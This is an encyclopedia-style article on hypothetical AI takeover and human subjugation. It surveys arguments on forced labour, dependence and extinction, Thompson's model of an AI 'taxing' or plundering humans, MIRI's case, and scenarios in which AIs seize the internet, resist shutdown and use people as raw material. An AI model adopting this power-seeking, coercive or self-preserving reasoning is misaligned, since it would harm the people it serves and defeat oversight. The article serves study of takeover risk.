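# Humans under AI rule: forced labour, dependence and resistance after an AI takeover

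## What it means for humans to be subjugated by AI

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize effectively all power, against the intentions of the people who built them. Most writing on the subject asks how likely such an event is and whether humanity would survive it. Fewer writers ask how the survivors would live. They might have to work for their new rulers. They might live on without being of any use to them, or eventually become unable to feed themselves without the machines. No AI takeover has occurred, so every answer is to some degree speculative.

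### The main terms

The AI in these scenarios is usually *misaligned*, which means that its aims conflict with what its developers intended. Often it is also a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Neither term implies malice. Nor does a misaligned AI have to be conscious to be a threat, though people commonly suppose so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that developers train AI systems in complex strategic behaviour whether or not the systems strategise consciously. Some writers use "misaligned" more strictly. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) takes it to mean that the AI gives zero weight to human welfare. That is a stronger assumption, since an AI could have aims nobody intended and still place some small value on human lives, which might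 matter a great deal to the survivors.

*Disempowerment* means that humans lose the ability to decide what happens to them and to the world, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Subjugation* is narrower and means that humans survive, but AI systems decide how they live and humans cannot overrule them. A subjugated person might still be comfortable. *Coerced labour* is work that people do under threat of harm or of losing necessities, rather than for pay they freely accept. *Dependence* means that one party cannot survive or function without the other. It can be mutual, for example if an AI needed human technicians to keep its power stations going while the technicians needed the AI to run the grid.

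Policy documents mostly use another phrase, *loss of control*. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it means that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people who passively cede control and AI systems that actively undermine it. Loss of control under either definition does not guarantee subjugation, which requires human survivors and an AI that rules them. A program that copied itself across rented servers until nobody could switch it off would be a clear loss of control, but it might rule no one. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), because enough disruption caused by AI would be sufficient.

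### Power over and power to

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that if AI systems gain power, humans do not necessarily lose it, because "power" has two meanings. *Power over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone always loses when another gains illegitimate power over them, but people can often gain power to do things without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients.

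The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Money, energy and computing equipment help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue them. Bales notes that this is a claim about "power to". Concluding directly from it that AI systems will rule humans confuses "power to" with "power over".

Someone can have power over people without harming them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales therefore uses *domination* only for illegitimate power over people, and adds two other ways humans could be disempowered. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to make a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing something worthwhile. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's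 collective influence over the course of civilisation.

These conditions can occur separately. If humanity kept most of the Earth's resources while AI systems took the rest of the galaxy, people would have no say in most of what happened but could otherwise run their own affairs. Under a mild AI dictator, people would be dominated and disenfranchised but could still live well. Forced labourers would probably suffer all three conditions.

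Subjugation, as defined above, is closest to domination that an AI actually exercises. In a weaker sense of domination, which goes back to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the mere ability to control people is enough. Bales thinks domination in this weaker sense would follow fairly directly if uncaring AIs held the main military and economic systems. It is much less clear whether they would use that ability.

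An AI might have two reasons to subjugate humans. Their labour could serve its goals, and controlling them would stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Subjugation for these reasons would require an AI of intermediate capability, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not overpower humanity, while a very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear. If AI capabilities grow fairly continuously, some system will presumably pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any AI strong enough to rule people may already be too strong to gain anything from doing so. Uneven abilities would widen the zone. For example, an AI that could win a war but could not yet run a mine would still have a use for human labour.

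The two motives could also fade at different times. People who were useless as workers might still be able to build a rival AI, so a ruler could have reason to police them long after it had stopped employing them.

The argument that AI would dominate humans also assumes that force works better than trade. An AI that wanted human labour could instead become rich and hire people, which need not make their lives worse and might improve them. Violence invites retaliation, and in a world with several powerful AI systems, humans could ally with some against others. Bales grants that economic pressure and manipulation can also become ways of controlling people, but an argument for domination that relies on them is longer and less certain than one in which force is the best method.

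Whether an AI would subjugate people depends largely on how far its goals reach. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to rule anyone. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might extract all the work it could from people and treat even minor interference as a threat. It might also take the land and energy that people need to live. That danger exists even outside the Goldilocks zone, because an AI can ruin human lives by taking resources without giving anyone orders.

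Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants all the assumptions of its best-known proponents, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He gives no probability estimate. His paper is useful because it breaks the question "would AI enslave us?" into smaller ones, several of which are about timing and economics and have little to do with an AI's attitude to people.

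### The possible outcomes

Writers on the aftermath of a takeover, or of a slower transfer of power, mostly have one of five outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Why humans are alive | Whether they can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI systems | They are not | The question does not arise |
| Forced work | AI systems, which direct human labour by threat | Their work is worth more to the AI than their keep | No, unless a rival AI would take them in |
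| Survival without a use | AI systems | Keeping them is cheap, or the AI places some value on them | Probably only if the AI does not mind |
| Dependence | AI systems, which run whatever people live on | The systems go on supplying them | In principle, but they could not survive outside |
| Peaceful loss of influence | AI systems, after people hand over decisions bit by bit | Nobody has set out to harm them | At first, and less easily as more of society runs on AI |

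The column on leaving matters because a ruler has to treat its subjects better if they can go elsewhere. In Thompson's formal model, an AI takes less from humans who can flee to a competing AI, since driving them away would cut its future income. If they are trapped, a patient AI still leaves them part of what they produce, but they fare worse.

Sources disagree about whether forced work belongs on the list. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that enslaving humans would be a poor way to get labour, because robots would be cheaper and more reliable and a superintelligence would not need human thought. The paper also describes a "zookeeper" outcome, in which the AI keeps some people alive and cares for them to some extent, and it argues that keeping humans happy would take a sufficiently advanced AI almost no resources. Thompson's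 ruler, by contrast, has an interest in what humans will produce next year. The disagreement is mainly about whether human work would still be worth anything, and less about how an AI would treat workers it wanted.

The situations in the last two rows don't require violence. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote because deciding is tiring, and who end up as "happy slaves". A peaceful loss of influence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment when it happens step by step, is not strictly speaking a takeover, because no one seizes anything. The table includes it because people could end up just as unable to overrule AI systems as they would be after a takeover.

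The rows can also be stages of one history. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some people accept a government of AI systems, others refuse, and a global war follows. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives under AI control. Meanwhile the AI systems build enough robots to run an economy without humans, who do not notice because they no longer have the power to investigate. The AI systems then use the living world, including people, as raw material. The scenario is meant only as a conceivable path and does not indicate how likely that path is. But it shows why life in the first years after a takeover may be a poor guide to life later.

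### How writers posed the question before 2025

The idea that machines would spare humans because they need them is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a mock-scientific letter published in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected machines to treat humans kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them, dispose of their dead and help them reproduce. He thought this security would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He nonetheless closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

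A century and a half later, contributors to an online forum collected arguments of this kind under the label "they will need us". Some proposed that a superintelligence would keep humans to study how intelligent life arises and what aliens might be like. Another suggestion was that humans would serve as a backup, able to rebuild a technological civilisation if all the machines failed. Others replied that being needed does not guarantee a good life. They are right, because an AI that cannot do without humans has as much reason to stop them from leaving as it has to keep them alive.

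People often confuse the claim that AI would need humans with the claim that AI would gain by trading with them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviewed the trade argument in a survey of proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. In the economist Robin Hanson's hopeful version, AGIs that respected property law might let humanity "retire" on its savings, just as younger people do not band together to rob the old. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that gains from trade protect humans only if the AGIs lack the will or the opportunity to replace them with a better trading partner. They cited Britain's working horses, whose number fell from a peak of 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. A horse could always have kept its job at some wage, but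 that wage no longer paid for its feed. The survey also suggested that humans could become dependent on AGIs if AGIs came to do the vast majority of the work in society.

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* contains the best-known catalogue of outcomes. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its twelve scenarios for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies. In several of them, humans live alongside an AI they cannot overrule. A "benevolent dictator" runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. A "protector god" maximises happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate. In other scenarios, AI gets rid of humanity ("conquerors")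 or replaces it so gracefully that people regard the machines as their children ("descendants").

By the definition used here, people are as subjugated under the benevolent dictator as under the zookeeper. Life feels different to them in the two scenarios, but who makes the decisions hardly changes. No AI puts humans to work in any of Conn's twelve summaries, and the only slave is the machine in "enslaved god", which humans confine and exploit.

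### The kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from AI systems that exist now. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems were not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* pointed to evidence of systems using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and recommended tracking precursors such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. Such experiments are relevant to whether AI could escape human control, but they provide almost no evidence about what it would do with people afterwards.

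Most writers on human subjugation by AI rely on argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) surveys the main threat models. These are arguments, based on either how developers train AI or first principles about power-seeking, that misaligned systems would try to disempower humanity. They focus on how humans would lose power and cover daily life under AI rule in much less detail. Expert judgement is no more reliable, since experts disagree widely even about how likely loss of control is.

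Formal models like Thompson's are more exact, but their conclusions about what a self-interested AI would do depend on assumed payoffs. The models cannot show that these assumptions are right, for instance that humans would still produce something worth taking.

Historical comparisons have the same weak point. Thompson's examples include Viking raiders and feudal lords who took tribute from serfs, while Sotala and Yampolskiy use the workhorse. A lord had reason to keep his serfs alive because he lived off their harvest, but nobody had a comparable reason to keep breeding carthorses once engines were cheaper. Whether humans would be more like the serfs or the carthorses depends on how much their labour would be worth to an AI, and how long it would keep that value.

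## The view that surviving humans would soon be killed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. If they are right, AI rule over living humans would be brief or would never begin.

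Much of their case against human usefulness is in the online supplement that MIRI publishes with the book. One of its pages, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal and wipes out humanity in the process. The authors treat survival as a niche case, but they do not claim certainty. They compare the book's title to what one might shout at a friend about to drink poison.

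### The argument in steps

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares put the argument in one sentence: if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. At more length, it runs like this:

1. A superintelligence with goals of its own picks the cheapest means of achieving them.
2. People are almost never the cheapest means to anything.
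3. So the AI has no lasting reason to keep people, unless it cares about them for their own sake.
4. It does not care about them, and it has other uses for the land, energy and matter they live on. Taking these kills them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (September 2024), Yudkowsky argued against expecting an AI with goals modest enough to leave most of the Earth alone. Easygoing systems are less profitable, so companies would keep building more driven ones. A lazy AI might build a hard-working successor, because that could take the least effort. And an AI with a hundred different goals would seek more energy if even one of them could always be served better by having a little more. His evidence is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and the model found a way to start it and retrieve the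 answer. This shows persistence at a task people had set, but it is only weak evidence that a system would seek all the energy it could get.

The argument rests on the claim that people are almost never the most efficient means to an AI's ends. MIRI's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that humans would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. In chess, a human working with an AI beats a human alone but loses to the AI alone, and doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. An AI that wanted diverse views could design minds that vary far more than human ones do. But chess and diagnosis are tasks of judgement, so they are weak evidence of how soon machines could replace the people who repair power lines.

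MIRI's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that an AI would be unlikely to keep humans alive for something they produce, such as art or scientific truth, as some people hope, because it could almost always get what it valued more efficiently without them. The paper uses symmetry as an example. Human bodies are symmetrical and humans make a lot of wheels, but an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. The same objection applies to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, since there are better ways to generate both.

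MIRI argues that even an AI that needed humans in particular would treat them badly. If it wanted symmetrical humans, for example, the most efficient way to keep them would be to clone or breed the most symmetrical ones and store them in farms. Humans similarly still have no better source of eggs than hens, but farmers bred hens to lay faster and keep many of them in terrible conditions because that is cheap. The AI's farms would not last either, because it would look for a substitute for humans, just as startups are already trying to make beef without cows. The book has a similar example, which the blogger Scott Alexander describes in a 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten. A chatbot called Mink, built to maximise conversation, becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat with it all day. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills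 the humans.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than the book's title. MIRI usually says that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, which is consistent with an AI keeping unhappy people in cages. To rule out a permanent human farm, Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that a superintelligence could always build something better than a human for whatever it wanted done.

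If the AI could do without human labour, people would survive only if it cared about them. MIRI's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* points out that a few horses stayed useful after the car arrived, and that people kept the other survivors because they liked them.

People might instead survive by trading with the AI. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. To have 30 of each without trade, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

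But this calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Freedonia might gain more by seizing Sylvania's land, if it could produce more there than Sylvania could offer in trade. An AI would likewise compare what it could buy from humans with what it could make from their share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if trading with humans turned out to be worth more.

Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that an AI would spare the Earth because the solar system is so large. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by about one part in two billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. The fact that Arnault could easily afford it doesn't give him a reason to pay.

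An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable without touching the Sun, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi, 2024) warns that if energy use keeps growing at about its current rate, the heat could make the planet much less habitable for humans within hundreds of years. An AI economy that grew faster would reach that point sooner.

### The charge of wishful thinking

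Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who imagine AIs having a use for humans usually start from an outcome they would like, such as a world where AIs keep humans around, and then invent reasons why an AI might want it too. They argue that people should first ask what the AI wants and how it could get more of that efficiently, and only then whether that would involve living people.

The criticism is fair to anyone who infers human happiness from an AI's love of truth or beauty. It is much less fair to people who predict forced labour, because nobody wishes for that. A motive for believing something also doesn't make it false, and whether an AI would need human technicians in its first years of power depends on the state of robotics.

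### Soares's further reasons

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) adds several reasons why an AI that did not care about people would not leave them alone.

One objection is that there is far more energy in the rest of the solar system than on Earth. Soares replies that the AI can harvest both, so what matters is whether living things contain more energy than it takes to collect it. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Although this is a small gain, he argues that even a small head start might let the AI's probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

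A second reason is security, since people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than setting up surveillance good enough to catch every attempt. Carl Shulman disagreed in a comment on the post, arguing that an AI society could maintain several superintelligent guards for every human without using much energy compared with what human bodies use.

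Soares also responds to the observation that humans have not killed all the cows. He argues that people keep cows partly because they cannot yet take a cow apart and turn it into something more useful. An AI that could do this with humans might turn them into better trading partners, or into machines that need no payment.

In the post, he argues only that an AI would kill humans if it were utterly indifferent to them. He leaves it to other arguments to address whether an AI would be that indifferent.

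### Subjugation as a stage before extinction

Even in Yudkowsky and Soares's own story, the AI, Sable, does not kill everyone as soon as it can, because at first it needs people to maintain the data centres it runs on. It spreads through the economy, and for a while things go fairly well for people. Once it has enough automated factories and robots, or some better manufacturing technology, it either kills people directly or expands its industry until they die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this as a forecast. MIRI's *Why did you pick this setup?* says that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, but that all paths lead to the same endpoint.

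Sable's humans hardly know that they have a ruler. The scenario of pacified survivors in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, is closer to open subjugation. It goes through these stages:

1. Companies begin to sell AGI, but a strong taboo forbids such systems to do anything that affects people without their consent. The systems therefore work inside special facilities and act on the outside world through human employees.
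2. The employees spend their days carrying out instructions that robots could follow if the rules allowed it. The instructions are always kind and helpful, but many employees feel demoralised. Companies run this way do so well that people entrust AGI with ever broader goals, such as making sure that a business turns a profit.
3. A less restricted AI that runs a social media service has picked up a human-like desire to survive. It obtains a copy of an AGI, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.
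4. More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept them as a government. They would rather ally with a rising power than oppose it.
5. The AGIs' side wins the war that follows, in which a large part of humanity dies.
6. Many of the pampered survivors fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them and prevent more fighting.
7. Once robots can run the economy, the AGIs turn the living world, humans included, into fuel and building material for new AI systems.

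The AGIs' attitude to people need not change during this sequence. As long as the economy needs the survivors, entertaining them takes fewer resources than fighting them. Once the robots are ready, that reason for kindness disappears. Survivors who took their comfort as a sign of goodwill would be wrong, and they could not discover the mistake from their daily lives.

The humans who sided with the AGIs gain only time. They are useful during the war and for some years afterwards, but nothing in the story obliges the AGIs to honour the bargain after that. Such a bargain would be worth much only if it gave people some power that they kept once they stopped being useful.

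The scenario does not explain why the AGIs need human bodies as material when so much else is available. Soares's claim that an indifferent AI would harvest everything worth the effort would explain this, but only if the AGIs are indifferent.

The same paper describes a slower route in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots win legal rights, take over nearly all paid work, and become the main customers as well as the main producers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and people cannot outbid machines for the land. Humans protest but have little money or political power left, and machines quickly kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture. In this scenario, humans never live as pampered subjects, and no AI needs to seize power.

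### How much capability and how much indifference the argument needs

The claim that people are never the most efficient means to an end depends most on AI being extremely capable. To do without humans, AI systems would have to do the manual work in mines and chip factories as well as office work. In Asterisk's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a system that could do this *self-sufficient AI*. Until an AI reached that point, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. Turning humans into better trading partners would take far more advanced technology still, but an AI could ruin the climate or take over farmland without it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible danger to people than a Dyson sphere.

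Weaker AIs have the strongest security motive for killing humans. Christiano thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could protect itself from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. But a weak AI would also need human labour the most. It might kill a great many people, yet it would have good reason to keep the others working under close watch.

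Total indifference to humans matters a great deal, but mainly at the last step. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth livable might also delay its expansion by about a month. If an AI would lose so little by sparing humans, even a slight wish for them to survive could be enough reason to do so.

MIRI's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* replies that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. One that valued "free people getting what they want" might still keep people apart so they could not hurt each other, hold them to the values of the 2020s for ever, or edit them to suit its other tastes. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he would count replacing people with an improved imitation as killing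 them.

This reply supports the claim that the future would be bad better than the claim that everyone would die. In several of MIRI's examples, people survive under rulers they cannot overrule. An AI that cared about humans in a slightly wrong way could subjugate them permanently.

People could also die even if every AI cared about them a little. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. Expanding a few days sooner makes almost no difference to AI systems as a group, but it could let one of them win a war, so that system might strip the Earth of resources even if it would prefer not to.

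The probabilities people give are personal judgements, and they differ widely. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on the post, first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that it would kill more than half. Alexander guesses that MIRI's probability of AI wiping out humanity is around 95 to 99 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable, since it also depends on how likely a takeover is.

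Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its developers intend, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. How gradually AI improves before a takeover could also affect how long people survive after one. Alexander mainly objects that in the Sable story a single AI leaps from safe to dangerous because of an invented technique. He finds it more plausible that many competing AIs would improve over several years and that people would gradually hand them the economy. AI systems could then be in charge for years while still needing people to run the power stations.

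## The view that an AI ruler would keep humans working

An AI that took control while it still needed people to run the power stations would have a reason to keep those people alive. Thompson turns this idea into a formal model, in which the AI does not care about people but wants something they own. In his running example, it wants to make as many paperclips as possible and can either buy or steal the zinc it needs from humans.

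Thompson asks when such an AI would hold back from stealing, and he considers four cases, each with fewer protections for humans. In the first, people can punish theft. In the second, they can only flee to a rival AI. In the third, a single AI rules, and in the fourth, that AI has only one chance to take anything.

### Punishment and flight

In the first setting, governments can still hurt an AI that steals, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains most by stealing without being punished, less by paying the market price, and least by stealing and being punished. Punishing the AI also harms humans, so they will do it only if letting the theft pass would harm them more. The AI buys the zinc if it can see that humans would punish theft, and steals it otherwise.

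A threat of punishment therefore protects only what is valuable enough to justify enforcement. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. His game has a single round, so it leaves out an AI that repeatedly takes too little to make punishment worthwhile. In any case, an AI does not yet rule people who can still punish it effectively.

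In the second setting, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. Each can rob the people in its own area but not the other AIs. The game now repeats for ever. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never bring it back. That gives the AI a reason to *skim*, or take little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for subjects by robbing them less.

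For this to work, people must be able to leave and have somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival AI might take less because it has less use for zinc or because it is more benevolent. He accepts that the AIs might collude, in which case people would be trapped.

### A single ruler

With nowhere to flee, people depend on their ruler having what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest*, a stake in its subjects' output that gives it a reason not to ruin them. A ruler who collects from a village every year loses income if the village starves next year, while a robber who is passing through loses nothing.

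In each period, Thompson's sole ruler can buy zinc, take all of it, or tax. Taxing means taking a share and leaving people enough that they still have an incentive to produce. The AI never buys, because taxing gets it zinc without payment. The choice between the other two depends on three quantities:

- S is what the AI gains in the first period if it takes everything.
- T is what it gains in each period if it taxes.
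- s is what it gains in each later period after taking everything, when people no longer have the means or the incentive to produce much.

S is larger than T, which is larger than s. The choice also depends on the AI's *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 100 next period is worth 90 now, and a gain of 100 the period after that is worth 81.

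Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now plus s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore does at least as well by taxing if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by taxing, and the denominator is how far its income falls after it has taken everything.

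Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 5. The threshold is 60/95, or about 0.63. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 145, so the AI taxes. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 105, so the AI takes everything and ruins its subjects.

Under the formula, the ruler taxes people instead of robbing them only because robbery does lasting damage, so people who recover well are more exposed to robbery. If they recovered enough to yield 30 in each later period instead of 5, the threshold would rise to about 0.86. If they could yield 40, no AI would be patient enough to tax them rather than rob them.

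Thompson expects an AI to be patient. It can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. A patient AI might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who expect to keep part of what they produce will produce more. He warns safety researchers that an AI that cares only about the near future would take everything at once if it gained power. Some have proposed building such AIs because they should be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown.

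### Patience and secure rule

A ruler that never dies may still act impatiently if it could lose its subjects. Suppose an AI has a δ of 0.99 but sees a 40 per cent chance in each period that a rival will permanently take its territory. It should value next period's tax at 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, of its face value. That is below the threshold of 0.63 in the example, so the AI would take everything now.

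There is some evidence that human rulers behave this way. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka et al., 2021) studies the FDLR, an armed group of Rwandan origin in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2009 the group was governing most of the villages in one chiefdom. It ran courts, collected taxes and rarely attacked the people it taxed. Kindness is unlikely to explain this restraint, because the group was notorious for its brutality and had weak ties to the local population. In an average year it took about $500 per village in poll tax, roughly six times what it took by pillage.

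In March 2009, Congolese and United Nations forces began an operation that drove the group into a nearby forest. It could no longer tax the villages but could still raid them. Its pillaging there rose by 350 per cent, while its pillaging in the other villages in the study did not change. A former member of an armed group told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". The sample is small, with 36 yearly observations of the taxed villages in the two years before the operation. The researchers checked other explanations, such as revenge and fighting with the army, and found that they did not account for the change.

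The published version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, reports that plunder did not rise in this way when the state negotiated with rebels. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

An earlier study of the same region, *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020), supports another part of the argument. It found that when the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed them and protected them, because coltan is too bulky for miners to hide. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, since gold itself is easy to hide. People were better off with a settled armed group than among roving bandits, but people who now live under ordinary governments would start from a much better position.

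These studies support Thompson's claim that a selfish ruler with secure control over its subjects has a reason to restrain itself. They also suggest that subjects are in most danger when the ruler is losing control. If several AIs were fighting over the same territory, each might take everything of value from it before another could.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last setting, the ruler has no stake in the future. For example, many AIs might have a weak claim on the same people, so each gets only one chance to take their zinc. Taxing is pointless in that case, because the AI will not be back to collect next year's share.

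People still have one form of leverage, because the AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. They move first, and since the AI would take any surplus, they can choose to produce only what they need to live, which is too little to be worth stealing. The AI can then either use its time elsewhere, which is worth I, or pay now for zinc that people will produce later. That zinc is worth E on delivery, but only βE at the time of payment, where β is the discount factor for the wait. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E. If I is 30 and E is 50, for example, it pays when β is at least 0.6. People then deliver the zinc, because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they have.

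The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns and were usually stronger than the villages they visited. Villagers responded by leaving the rubber and wax uncollected until a trader had paid for them. They took payment in goods they soon used up, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, so the trader could not take it back by force. The debt also gave the trader a reason to protect the villagers, because they had to stay alive to deliver what they owed. Leeson's evidence is the reports of about 20 European travellers, not a systematic record.

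This method worked badly against traders who wanted slaves, because a village can leave its rubber in the forest but its people are always there to be seized. According to Leeson, travellers rarely mentioned these credit arrangements in the first half of the century but often did later, after the slave trade in Angola was abolished in 1836 and slavery in 1858.

An AI ruler that wanted human labour would be in the position of the slave trader, and could threaten people until they produced. In the model, the AI can take goods from people living at subsistence level, leave them alone or pay them, but it cannot hurt them for refusing to mine. If it could, refusing to produce would no longer be safe, whether or not people could organise a strike.

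Thompson's payoffs do not quite fit his description of the settings as getting steadily worse for humanity. People who are paid in advance get their best possible result, while those under the sole ruler lose part of their output in every period. This is because he lets people refuse to produce in the last setting but gives them no choices in the one before. His results depend heavily on which moves he allows each side, and it is hard to know which moves people would really have.

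### Enslavement

Thompson treats slavery as a variant of rule by a single AI. A slave owner has a right to someone else's output and does not pay the market price for it. The calculation is the same as for taxation, he argues, so a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract from them in the long run. Self-interest would also keep it from gratuitous cruelty, such as torture that reduced their output.

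That protection does not cover profitable cruelty. It also gives the owner no direct reason to feed people who will never again produce as much as they consume, such as the very old. Its value depends on how often cruelty is profitable, which economists have studied for human masters.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model of an employer who can use force. It works as follows:

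1. The employer spends money on "guns", which stands for anything that makes it costly for a worker to refuse, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts.
2. The employer offers a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. The worker either accepts or runs away. A runaway gets whatever life outside offers, minus the harm that the guns do.
4. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work. More effort makes success more likely, but the employer sees only the result.

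The main finding is that force and effort rise together. Someone who works harder succeeds more often, so the employer has to pay the wage more often. Guns let the employer offer a lower wage, which saves more money the more often the wage is due. Anything that makes effort more valuable to the employer therefore also leads to more force.

Workers are therefore worse off under a more productive master. If its technology made each human worker more valuable, a superintelligence would have more reason to coerce them. In the model, coercion always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, because it is an inefficient way to transfer well-being from one to the other. When force takes very few resources, people work so hard that the extra output is worth less than the effort they put into it.

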